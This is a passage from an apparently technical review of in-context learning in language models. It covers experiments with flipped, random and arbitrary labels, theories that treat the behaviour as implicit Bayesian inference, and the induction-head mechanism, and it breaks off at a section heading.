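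The experiment flipped the labels in the demonstrations but not in the test questions, so a low score is evidence of learning. A model that has picked up the reversed rule calls a good review negative and is marked wrong, while one that ignores the demonstrations calls it positive and is marked right. Guessing would score 50%, and a model that is normally right 80% of the time would score 20% if it reversed all its answers. A score well below 50% therefore means that the model is systematically reversing its answers, which it could only have learned to do from the prompt.

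The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% when every label in the demonstrations was flipped. The tasks had two labels, so the model gave the reversed answer about 77% of the time. Small models kept giving the ordinary answers, and their accuracy often stayed above 50%. The GPT-3 models, including the largest, fell to about the level of guessing but not below it, so the demonstrations had weakened their usual associations without replacing them.

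In another experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with meaningless words, so that "foo" meant negative and "bar" meant positive. The model had to learn what the labels meant from the demonstrations. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM's accuracy was close to chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above chance with 540 billion.

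Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of people's instructions and good responses, seems to have made the PaLM models better at learning arbitrary labels but more likely to follow the ordinary meanings of words. The tuned version of the smallest PaLM beat the original by 9.6 points when the labels were "foo" and "bar". When the labels were flipped, the tuned models never fell below guessing, while the original PaLM fell to 31%. The second effect is not always as strong, since text-davinci-002 came from an instruction-tuned family and followed the flipped labels most of the time.

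### Task recognition and task learning

Random labels and meaningless labels test different abilities. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, called them task recognition and task learning. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the demonstrations and then relying on training to do it. They defined it as the case in which scrambling the pairs would make no difference to the prediction:

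$$p(y \mid x,\, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x,\, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

The left side depends on which label is paired with which input, while the right side depends only on the inputs and labels as separate collections. The pairing matters in task learning because the model learns the relation between inputs and labels from it.

Pan and colleagues measured task recognition with random labels and task learning with abstract labels, such as numbers. Their prompts did not describe the task. They drew a new assignment of numbers to classes for every test question, because numbers also have associations, and "0" tends to suggest "negative". The tests covered 16 classification datasets and three model families, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

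Accuracy with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, even the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 scored about 10 points above chance. Accuracy with abstract labels started low in small models and rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 was as accurate with abstract labels as with ordinary ones. The result of Min and colleagues therefore holds best for small models and short prompts, where accuracy comes mostly from task recognition.

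Experiments with abstract labels may still overstate how much a model learns. A model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones only has to learn that the good ones are labeled "1" in this prompt. Pan and colleagues acknowledged that the model might connect the pattern to a concept from training, which would make what they called task learning an advanced form of task recognition.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, looked for a task that could not have been in the training data. They collected private messages that two of them had exchanged and tested whether models could identify who wrote each one. A model may have learned in general that people write differently, but it cannot have learned these two people's habits from the web. Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters beat guessing and improved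 with more example messages, and the larger models did better. Of all the models tested, only a small instruction-tuned one failed to beat guessing. The demonstrations must have supplied the link between each style and a name.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both abilities in models at different stages of pretraining and found that the abilities compete. Models with more competition were worse at in-context learning.

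### Why the studies reached different answers

Kossen and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment, reached a different conclusion from Min and colleagues, and gave four reasons for the difference. Min and colleagues had looked only at the models' final answers, not at the probabilities behind them. They had used at most 16 demonstrations, although random labels do more damage in longer prompts. They had tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters. And on some tasks their models were close to guessing even with correct labels, so random labels could not make them much worse.

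Measuring only accuracy can hide a large effect of random labels. Suppose a model gives the right label a probability of 0.9 after correct demonstrations and 0.6 after random ones. Its accuracy doesn't change, because the right label is still the most probable, but the log probability of that label falls by 0.41 nats, from −0.11 to −0.51. On film reviews, random labels lowered it by about that much for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 0.42 nats on average. The 70-billion-parameter version did worse with random labels on all nine tasks.

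The studies with altered labels also scored models' answers differently, so the same kind of behaviour can score high in one paper and low in another.

| Experiment | Labels in the demonstrations | Answer that counts as correct | Sign that the model uses the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Random | Ordinary label | A large drop in accuracy |
| Jerry Wei and colleagues, flipped | Reversed | Ordinary label | Accuracy below 50% |
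| Kossen and colleagues, flipped | Reversed | Reversed label | Accuracy above 50% |
| Pan and colleagues | Arbitrary symbols | The assigned symbol | Accuracy above guessing |

These differences explain much of the disagreement. Random labels do little harm to a small model with a short prompt and a familiar task. Labels matter more with large models, long prompts and measures based on probability. The apparent conflict over the largest GPT-3 also comes mostly from a difference between tests. Pan and colleagues found that it could learn arbitrary labels, while Jerry Wei and colleagues grouped it with the small models because it could not learn familiar labels that had been flipped. Kossen and colleagues found that models learn arbitrary labels faster than flipped ones, which would explain both results.

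Wei and colleagues wrote that small models do not change their predictions when they see flipped labels, but Kossen and colleagues found that even 7-billion-parameter models often do. The two groups also disagreed about whether a model can fully override its training. In Kossen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on flipped labels rose well above guessing, but the models stayed less confident than with ordinary labels, and the gap stopped closing as the prompt grew. Telling the models that the labels were reversed helped at first but made no difference later. Both findings could be true of the same model, because a model can give the reversed answer most of the time and still be unsure of it.

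Newer experiments have not settled either point. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that prompts cannot override the meanings of labels at that size. Judged by the ordinary labels, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 47.4% of the film reviews correctly after eight flipped demonstrations, compared with 92.5% after correct demonstrations. The lower score is close to chance and far from a full reversal. But the model's accuracy on sentiment tasks fell by only 5 to 10 points with one flipped demonstration and by more than 40 with eight, so its answers were still shifting when the experiment stopped. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models with little more than a billion parameters did learn flipped labels, including state-space models, which process text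 through a running memory instead of attention.

The kind of task also matters. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested models on whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. The models did very poorly with demonstrations alone, and fine-tuning worked much better. Reversing an answer may be harder when the model must first work it out than when it can answer immediately, as with the sentiment of a film review.

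Size still matters in models that process both images and text. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) compares questions whose answers match what a model has learned to expect with questions where the picture contradicts it. For a 32-billion-parameter model, demonstrations raised accuracy by 15.1 points on the contradictory pictures and lowered it by 1.6 points on the others. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains depended less on whether the picture contradicted expectations. The demonstrations helped the larger models rely on the picture rather than teaching them a reversed rule.

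### When correct demonstrations do harm

Demonstrations can mislead a model even if every label is right. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, started with film reviews such as "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful". They changed "can" to "can't" and the label from positive to negative, so the edited example was still labelled correctly. Each prompt had 32 demonstrations and an instruction that named the task.

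When they edited all 32, the accuracy of Llama-2-7B on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" lowered accuracy only slightly, so the models had not lost track of the task. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a prompt full of negated sentences leads a model to treat reversing the apparent sentiment as part of the rule, even for reviews with no negation. This fits Min and colleagues' emphasis on the distribution of the inputs.

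The effect is weaker in newer and larger models. The largest models in Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5 families, both released in the last year or so, were almost unaffected, while the smaller ones still lost some accuracy. On logic puzzles, Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to the demonstrations and shuffled their premises without changing the answers. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the hardest puzzles fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below the 53.0% it scored with no demonstrations.

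### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

The GPT-3 experiments used models trained only to continue text. Most people now use models also trained to follow instructions, which can often do a task without examples. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether worked examples still help these models with maths. The examples showed the reasoning step by step, a method called chain-of-thought prompting.

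After correcting a scoring error, Cheng and colleagues found that recent models did as well or better without demonstrations on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Models without demonstrations often put the answer inside a marked box, but the standard scoring program took the last number in the output as the answer, so it scored some correct answers as wrong. Demonstrations had seemed to help mostly because they showed models how to write the answer so that the program could read it. Even worked examples by stronger models brought little or no gain, and replacing half of their text with "XXX" usually did little harm. Older models such as Llama-2-7B, and the smallest recent ones, still improved a good deal with demonstrations.

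Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long solutions before answering, can do worse with examples. In *From Harm to Help*, Haonan Wang and colleagues (2025) retrieved problems similar to each test question and gave them to five smaller reasoning models, along with full solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points and three lowered it by up to 35. The competition has only 30 problems, so the exact figures are uncertain, but three examples also lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

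Wang and colleagues found that the models often mistook a similar problem for the same one and copied steps that did not apply. In one case, a demonstration about splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two groups led a model to reuse that split in a question about divisibility by 22. To fix this, they had the model compare the two problems, write down any method that carries over, and then solve the new problem without seeing the example. On AIME, this raised the score of GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, from 34.0% to 48.0%, and that of the reasoning model o1-mini by 2.7 points. The examples contained something useful, but the models could not use it while the full solution was in the prompt.

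The same pattern appears outside maths. In *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, instruction-tuned models gained little from demonstrations, while some untuned models gained more than ten points. Tuned models can recognize the task from the instruction alone, so the gap between their zero-shot and few-shot accuracy no longer includes the benefit of task recognition. A small gap therefore does not mean that they are worse at using context.

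Some instruction-tuned models still gain a lot from demonstrations when the instruction doesn't make clear how to approach the problem. Qiu and colleagues gave models hard logic puzzles with and without eight worked examples.

| Model | No demonstrations | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-4-4B | 61.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3% | 85.9% |
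| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0% | 87.1% |

The newest models gained less from demonstrations, but Qwen3.5-27B still gained about five points from a starting accuracy of 82%. A model's age and size do not reliably predict whether demonstrations will help it.

Demonstrations can also show a model what evidence to look for. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) measures how well models predict dementia from medical records. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with dementia above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Demonstrations raised the average score from 0.552 to 0.648, which is still weak. With worked examples in the prompt, the model's reasoning mentioned cognitive test results in 99% of cases, up from 70%, and neurological signs or delirium in 80%, up from 13%.

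The most capable models also benefit from demonstrations when a task is unfamiliar and they cannot reason at length before they answer. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), a model reads fruit names that trace a path through a hidden network and must name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. The experimenters suppressed written reasoning and allowed only a one-word answer. With 32 demonstrations, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra answered over 80% correctly. It did clearly worse when they shuffled the path, so it was using the structure of the network and not just ruling out unlikely fruit.

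## In-context learning as inference about a hidden task, from 2021

The prompt experiments suggested that demonstrations often help a model find a task it has already learned. Xie, Liang and colleagues had developed a theory based on this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), the year before Min and colleagues tried random labels. Xie and colleagues proposed that a language model learns during pretraining to infer what sort of document it is processing. The model uses the same ability on a few-shot prompt, where the demonstrations are evidence about a hidden task. It answers the query as if it were updating probabilities over the tasks that could have produced the prompt. Researchers call this implicit Bayesian inference, after Bayes' rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

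Xie and colleagues set out to explain few-shot prompting with input-output pairs. Brown and colleagues had defined in-context learning more broadly, to include prompts that contain only an instruction. Xie and colleagues measured accuracy on the query, not the fall in loss over the course of a text. But their reasoning also predicts that loss will fall, since a model that has read more of a document has more evidence about what sort of document it is.

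### Documents with hidden concepts

One example from Xie and colleagues is a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Short biographies on the web usually go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and Xie and colleagues suggest that the model recognizes this pattern in the prompt and continues it.

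In their simplified picture of pretraining text, every document has a hidden concept, written $\theta$, which occurs with some prior probability $p(\theta)$. The concept determines a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves through a series of unobserved states and emits a token at each one. For a biography, the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation", and the concept sets the probability of moving from each state to the next. The best way to predict the next token is to average the predictions of all the concepts, giving each one a weight equal to its probability given the text so far. For a prompt with $n$ demonstrations $S_n$ and a query $x$, the probability of the answer $y$ is

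$$p(y \mid S_n, x) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid S_n, x, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid S_n, x)$$

The last factor is the posterior, the probability of the concept given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the prior $p(\theta)$ times the probability that the concept would produce the prompt.

Suppose a model has learned two tasks from its training text, translating into formal French and translating into informal French, with prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Formal translations use "ça" for "that" 30% of the time and informal ones 60% of the time, so each demonstration with "ça" is twice as likely under the informal task. The odds on informal French start at one to four and double with every such demonstration. The posterior probability of the informal task is therefore 0.5 after two demonstrations, 0.8 after four, and 0.98 after eight. The model's probability of writing "ça" rises from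 0.36 with no demonstrations to 0.45 after two and 0.54 after four, even though it has not learned any French from the prompt.

### When the right concept wins

A few-shot prompt is odd text. In a biography, "German" leads to an occupation, not to the name of somebody else. The prompt is therefore improbable under every concept, including the right one, and the standard theorems about Bayesian learning assume that the data come from the model's own distribution. Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept can win anyway, under these assumptions:

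- The language model reproduces the distribution of its pretraining text exactly.
- The concept behind the prompt is one of the concepts in that distribution.
- A delimiter, such as a line break, separates the examples, and no concept makes it much more likely than another does.
- The start of each example resembles the text that follows a delimiter in pretraining documents.
- Under the prompt's concept, any hidden state can follow any other and every token can occur, so no prompt is impossible.

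The proof compares the weight of each wrong concept with that of the right one, $\theta^*$. After $n$ demonstrations this ratio behaves like $e^{nr}$, where $r$ is the average logarithm of how much more likely the wrong concept makes a demonstration. In the French example, $r$ is $\ln \tfrac12$, and ten demonstrations cut the relative weight of formal French to about a thousandth of its starting value. The ratio vanishes only if $r$ is negative for every wrong concept. A condition that Xie and colleagues call distinguishability guarantees this:

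$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of tokens in an example, and $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the average evidence that the $j$th token gives for $\theta^*$ over $\theta$. The terms on the right bound how much the unnatural joins between examples can distort the model's inference. Longer examples help because each token adds evidence while this bound stays the same. If the condition holds, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity. If it fails, the model's error still approaches the best possible error as the examples get longer.

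The theorem guarantees nothing for a prompt with five or ten demonstrations, and real language is not a mixture of hidden Markov models. In the philosophical paper on causal learning *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, Wu (2026) points out that the theorem does not show that arbitrary prompts in natural language produce Bayesian inference.

### The GINC experiments

Trained networks only approximate their pretraining distribution, so Xie and colleagues tested the theory on a small artificial dataset called GINC. They made 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in all, from five concepts. They trained transformers and LSTMs on them and prompted the networks with up to 64 demonstrations of 3 to 10 tokens each. Both kinds of network became more accurate with more demonstrations and with longer ones. The table shows the results for a vocabulary of 50 tokens, with 64 demonstrations of 10 tokens.

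| Network | Parameters | Loss on new pretraining text | Few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The LSTM did best, although Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs use distant text less well than transformers do. Xie and colleagues suggested that LSTMs resemble hidden Markov models. The result fits a theory that explains in-context learning by the structure of the training data, without reference to attention.

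They then changed the training data. Networks trained on a single concept gained nothing from demonstrations, and neither did networks trained on random sequences that contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. The networks therefore needed a mixture of concepts in training, not just varied sequences, to learn from demonstrations.

GINC reproduced three observations from GPT-3. Larger transformers were more accurate in context, even when their pretraining loss was the same. Reordering four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. In one version of the dataset, accuracy was lower with a few demonstrations than with none, but it recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues thought the unnatural format of the prompt distracted the model at first.

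The sensitivity to order is ambiguous evidence for the account. In the French example, the order of the demonstrations makes no difference because each one multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever it appears. Exact inference on GINC could depend slightly on order, since a hidden Markov model treats the whole prompt as one continuous document. But the variation could also come from errors in the trained network's approximation, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

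### Random labels and unfamiliar rules

The Bayesian account explains why random labels often do little harm. The inputs, the label words and the format are all evidence about the task, so scrambling the pairs removes only some of it. Suppose that under a sentiment task the right label has a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, while under an unrelated kind of text each label word has a probability of 0.01. A right label is 90 times as likely under the sentiment task as under the unrelated text, and a wrong label is 10 times as likely, so a prompt full of random labels still points strongly to sentiment. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab combined the theory with Min and colleagues' experiments in this way.

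The inference account can also explain flipped labels, as long as the reversed task has some prior probability. With the same figures, each flipped label is nine times as likely under reversed sentiment as under ordinary sentiment. Even if the reversed task starts out a million times less probable, seven flipped demonstrations are enough to make it the more probable of the two. This flexibility is also a weakness, because nobody knows the prior of a real language model, and almost any response to flipped labels is compatible with some prior. Kossen and colleagues found that models stayed less confident with flipped labels, even in long prompts. That is harder to explain, because the evidence for the reversed rule should have kept accumulating.

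The account is weakest on rules absent from training. A concept with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero, however many demonstrations support it. Xie and colleagues assumed that the prompt's concept occurs in pretraining, and in-context learning failed when they tested a transformer on five random concepts that did not. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) reserves the term "skill learning" for acquiring, in context, a way of generating data that did not occur in pretraining. The theorem does not cover that ability, so in Pan and colleagues' terms it is a theory of task recognition.

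This limit matters less when the concepts are broad. A model trained on many linear equations may treat "linear equation" as the concept and infer the coefficients, so an equation it has never seen still belongs to a familiar family. Xie and colleagues also suggested that a model might combine parts of concepts it learned separately, for example by applying a familiar operation, such as copying, to unfamiliar content. A Bayesian account can therefore explain how a model learns some new rules, but only if someone specifies the family of rules in advance.

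### The martingale test

Statisticians call a series of observations exchangeable if its order carries no information, as with repeated tosses of one coin or the patients in a randomized trial. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, derived a test from this. A Bayesian predictor that treats its data as exchangeable must give the same forecast for the next observation as for any later one:

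$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

This is the martingale property. If someone assumes that every bias of a coin is equally likely and then sees three heads in four tosses, the Bayesian forecast of heads on the next toss is 2/3. If the predictor generates the fifth toss itself, it generates heads with probability 2/3, which raises the forecast for the sixth toss to 5/7, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 4/7. The average forecast is still exactly 2/3, because a generated toss contains no new information about the coin. A language model violates the property if its average forecast drifts as its own generated tosses are added to the context.

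Falck and colleagues ran this test on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models, using coin tosses, numbers from a bell curve, and short descriptions of patients with and without a symptom and a disease. With 50 observed tosses and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, though GPT-4 did not. With 100 generated tosses, more models fell outside that range. On the bell-curve numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly in the main setting, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. Both models tested on the patient descriptions failed. A Bayesian predictor should also become less uncertain at a known rate as observations accumulate, but Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 did so too slowly. Falck and colleagues concluded that their results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

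The result rules out exact Bayesian prediction on exchangeable data, but not a broader version of the hypothesis. A model trained on web text may give some probability to a list of digits following a pattern or changing over time, and a Bayesian predictor that does so need not satisfy the martingale property. Xie and colleagues' own pretraining documents are not exchangeable, because the order of tokens in a hidden Markov model matters. But using a language model to fill in data for missing patients in a trial requires that the order of the data not matter, so the failure is a problem for that use whatever its cause.

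Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accepted that models don't exactly match a Bayesian predictor and measured the extra loss they incur compared with one. They proved that when a model sees the same examples in different orders, its average extra loss is the sum of the extra loss of a predictor that averages over the orders and a penalty for relying on a single order. With 256 examples of a random binary sequence, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version. With four symbols instead of two, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These scores mix 1% of uniform guessing into the model's probabilities.

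Both findings can be true, since small errors add up. An extra loss of 0.02 bits at each of 100 steps comes to two bits, which makes the whole sequence about four times less probable than it should be. The tasks in the second study are also close to counting. After 256 binary symbols, a Bayesian forecast is almost the same as the observed frequency, so a close match there shows little about how a model reaches its answer. The comparison is more informative with few examples, where the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the raw frequencies. Raw frequencies give zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared.

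### Comparisons with exact posteriors

Nobody can calculate the correct posterior for ordinary text, so Agarwal, Dalal and Misra trained small networks on tasks where it has an exact formula (*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, 2025). In one task, each sequence uses a new hidden rule that matches 20 input symbols one-to-one with 20 outputs, and the network sees the pairs one at a time. After 16 pairs, four outputs are left, so an ideal predictor gives each of them a 25% probability and has two bits of uncertainty. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such rules, far too many to memorize. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched the correct uncertainty to within 0.003 bits on average.

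Agarwal and colleagues note that if training sequences come from a family of tasks, the predictor with the lowest possible average loss is the Bayesian one, whatever the architecture, so Bayesian behaviour is not surprising in principle. They tested which networks can learn to behave this way. Besides the matching rules, they used tasks that involve tracking the state of a hidden Markov model and recalling the partner of a given cue. The first two columns give the average error in uncertainty, and the third gives accuracy.

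| Network | Matching rule | Hidden Markov model | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 bits | 0.049 bits | 100% |
| Mamba, a state-space model | 0.010 bits | 0.024 bits | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 bits | 0.411 bits | 0.5% |
| Feedforward network | 1.85 bits | 0.40 bits | about chance |

LSTMs had beaten transformers on GINC, whose text is also generated by hidden Markov models. The results probably differ because GINC has five fixed concepts, which a network can store in its weights, while Agarwal and colleagues drew a new hidden Markov model for every sequence and described it at the start of the text. Their LSTM therefore had to apply an unfamiliar description at each step.

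These comparisons measure uncertainty at every position in a sequence, so they are closer to measuring how loss falls along the sequence than few-shot accuracy. They also show Bayesian prediction only in networks trained on one artificial family of tasks.

Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, then tested whether a network can infer which family a rule belongs to. For example, a rule on the numbers 0 to 15 might shift every number by the same amount, wrapping around at 16, or be an arbitrary one-to-one matching. If both families are equally likely at first, one input-output pair doesn't help distinguish them, because any pair fits some shift. A second pair that fits the same shift has a probability of 1 under the shift family and 1/15 under the arbitrary one, so the posterior for a shift rises from 0.5 to 0.94. After a third such pair, it is 0.995.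 A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned this inference well when it saw ordinary numbers. When Dalal and colleagues gave the symbols new meanings in every sequence, with a key at the start, it failed completely, as did a version 112 times as large. An exact Bayesian predictor would do equally well in both cases, since the key supplies all the missing information.

The same network succeeded with rules that depend only on which symbol goes with which. For example, it could tell rules that swap symbols in pairs from rules that move them round in threes, with an error in the posterior below 0.001. Its trouble with shifts therefore came from combining the key with arithmetic. Large commercial language models' probabilities moved in the right direction on these tasks, but their error was about 55 times that of the purpose-trained network. That figure is rough, because Dalal and colleagues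 could see only part of the commercial models' probabilities.

Stronger evidence comes from predicting a network's mistakes. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on sequences in which each token combines two independent random processes. They then scrambled the token labels, so that the two halves were no longer independent. A Bayesian predictor with the original assumptions can never learn the new structure, and Feder and Urbanke calculated that it would keep losing 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian predictor was losing 2.299 bits and the transformer 2.309. When they changed both processes mid-sequence, the transformer's extra loss was 0.350 bits, compared with a predicted 0.345. The Bayesian account thus predicted the transformer's behavior, including its errors, on a source outside its training family. Transformers still need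 enough capacity to match the Bayesian predictor, though. When the way tokens combine the two processes was hidden and changed with every sequence, two-layer networks fell well short, and eight-layer networks with more training came close.

### Whether the network represents hypotheses

All these results concern a network's outputs. Implicit Bayesian inference can also mean that the network has an internal representation of each possible task, whose strength changes as evidence arrives. That claim is stronger and needs different evidence. Agarwal and colleagues write that their conclusion concerns the function from input to output.

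Identical predictions can come from different beliefs. A forecaster who is sure that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 0.5, and so does one who thinks the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. After one toss, the first forecaster still gives heads 0.5, while the second is certain that the next toss will match the first. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, give a similar case in regression, where two posteriors with very different shapes lead to the same average prediction.

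To recover more than the next prediction, Aswadi and colleagues had a trained transformer continue a sequence many times and calculated the hidden quantity from each completed sequence. For a network trained on coin tosses, that quantity is the share of ones. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the distribution of the results closely matched the exact posterior, and with no prompt it matched the prior from training. On regression prompts unlike the training data, the results matched neither of the two posteriors they had calculated, and they could not tell whether the network followed neither posterior or the method had failed. The method requires the network's continuations to be at least approximately exchangeable. Falck and colleagues found that large language models often fail a related test, and nobody yet knows whether the method works on those models.

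A network might compute a correct posterior without using it. Wu describes two systems that update the same probability in the same way and report it identically when asked, but only one uses it to classify new inputs. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from their reports, so they also have to intervene on the internal state and see whether behaviour changes. Agarwal and colleagues did some of this by ablation. Removing any layer from their matching-rule transformer raised its error more than tenfold, and one head in the first layer mattered far more than the others. This shows that the parts are necessary, but not that any of them represents a hypothesis.

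In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave the pretrained language model Llama-3.1-8B lists of words that traced random paths through one of two hidden networks, a four-by-four grid or a ring of 16 words. Some lists mixed the two. On the mixed lists, both layouts were recognizable in the model's activations at once, in separate directions. The researchers then subtracted the average activations on ring lists from those on grid lists and added the difference to the activations on new ring lists. This moved the model's predictions about 45% of the way towards the grid. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

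The steering result is good evidence that the model carries and uses information about which network it is in. Some of the other evidence is weaker. In late layers, replacing the activation at the last position with one from a grid text transferred the preference for the grid almost completely, but the activation there largely determines the next word anyway in those layers. A measure that should fall as neighbouring words move closer together inside the model instead rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828, as the text grew longer.

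Steering also worked much less well for connections that did not appear in the model's text. Kowalyshyn and colleagues concluded that the model combines a representation of the whole layout with attention heads that complete repeated patterns.

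## Induction heads, 2021 to 2022, and later work on how they form

An induction head is an attention head that completes repeated patterns by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, discovered these heads in 2021 while studying transformers small enough to understand from their weights. In March 2022 Olsson and colleagues, many of them from the same team, proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most of the in-context learning in language models of any size. The Anthropic team started from the parts of the network, whereas the Bayesian account gives a rule for getting from a prompt to a prediction without identifying which parts carry it out.

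### How two layers complete a repeated name

Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only transformers, which have no feedforward networks. In their one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied earlier tokens. In their two-layer model, several second-layer heads used the output of a first-layer head, and these turned out to be induction heads.

Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and, much later, "Ada" again, and that each name is one token. The two layers predict "Lovelace" like this:

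1. At "Lovelace", a first-layer head attends to the token just before it and adds a record of that token, "Ada", to the vector. This is a previous-token head, and it does the same at every position.
2. At the second "Ada", the induction head in the second layer computes a query that stands for "Ada".
3. The induction head computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The key at "Lovelace" therefore also stands for "Ada", so it matches the query.
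4. The induction head computes its values from the tokens themselves. It copies "Lovelace" to the second "Ada", which raises the score of "Lovelace" as the next token.

If the text has 200 positions and the matching one scores 8 while the others score 0, the softmax gives "Lovelace" 94% of the head's attention.

A one-layer model cannot find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy the word that followed it. Suppose one text begins "Ada Lovelace met Mary Shelley", another begins "Mary Lovelace met Ada Shelley", and both later end in "Ada". The next word should be "Lovelace" in the first text and "Shelley" in the second. In a one-layer model, each surname has the same key in both texts, so every head weighs the two surnames in the same proportion in both, and copying cannot give the right answer each time. In a two-layer model, the previous-token head in the first layer adds information about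 the preceding first name to each surname, so the surnames' keys in the second layer differ between the texts.

To check that the heads did not rely on which words usually go together, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights also had the expected form, with both the matrix that compares queries with keys and the matrix that turns an attended token into a prediction mostly mapping tokens to themselves.

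Chris Olah, one of the team, later reported that a software bug had distorted their diagram of the connections between heads. The corrected diagram kept the link to the previous-token head but showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so real induction heads can be more complicated than the four steps suggest. GPT-2 also seems to use another two-layer method. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that one of its heads finds the first "Ada" and copies its position to the second, and that the induction head then attends to the token after the first.

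### Why Olsson and colleagues measured loss

Few-shot learning of specific tasks had received more attention than the fall in loss over the course of a text, partly because a model that can do many tasks without fine-tuning changes the economics of training. Kaplan and colleagues had measured this fall in loss, and Olsson and colleagues chose it as the broader conception of in-context learning. Their in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over 10,000 texts of 512 tokens each. The token-loss difference is the same number with the opposite sign. A mechanism that completes repeated phrases is a more obvious candidate for explaining the fall in loss than for explaining how GPT-3 learned to unscramble words.

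Olsson and colleagues also needed a definition of induction heads that would work in models too large to analyse by reading their weights, so they defined them by their behaviour on a random sequence that occurs twice. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared (prefix matching) and raises that token's probability (copying). They hypothesised that such heads also complete looser patterns, in which the earlier tokens only resemble the current ones, and that this accounts for most in-context learning in large models. They gave six arguments for this hypothesis, based on 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads.

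### The phase change

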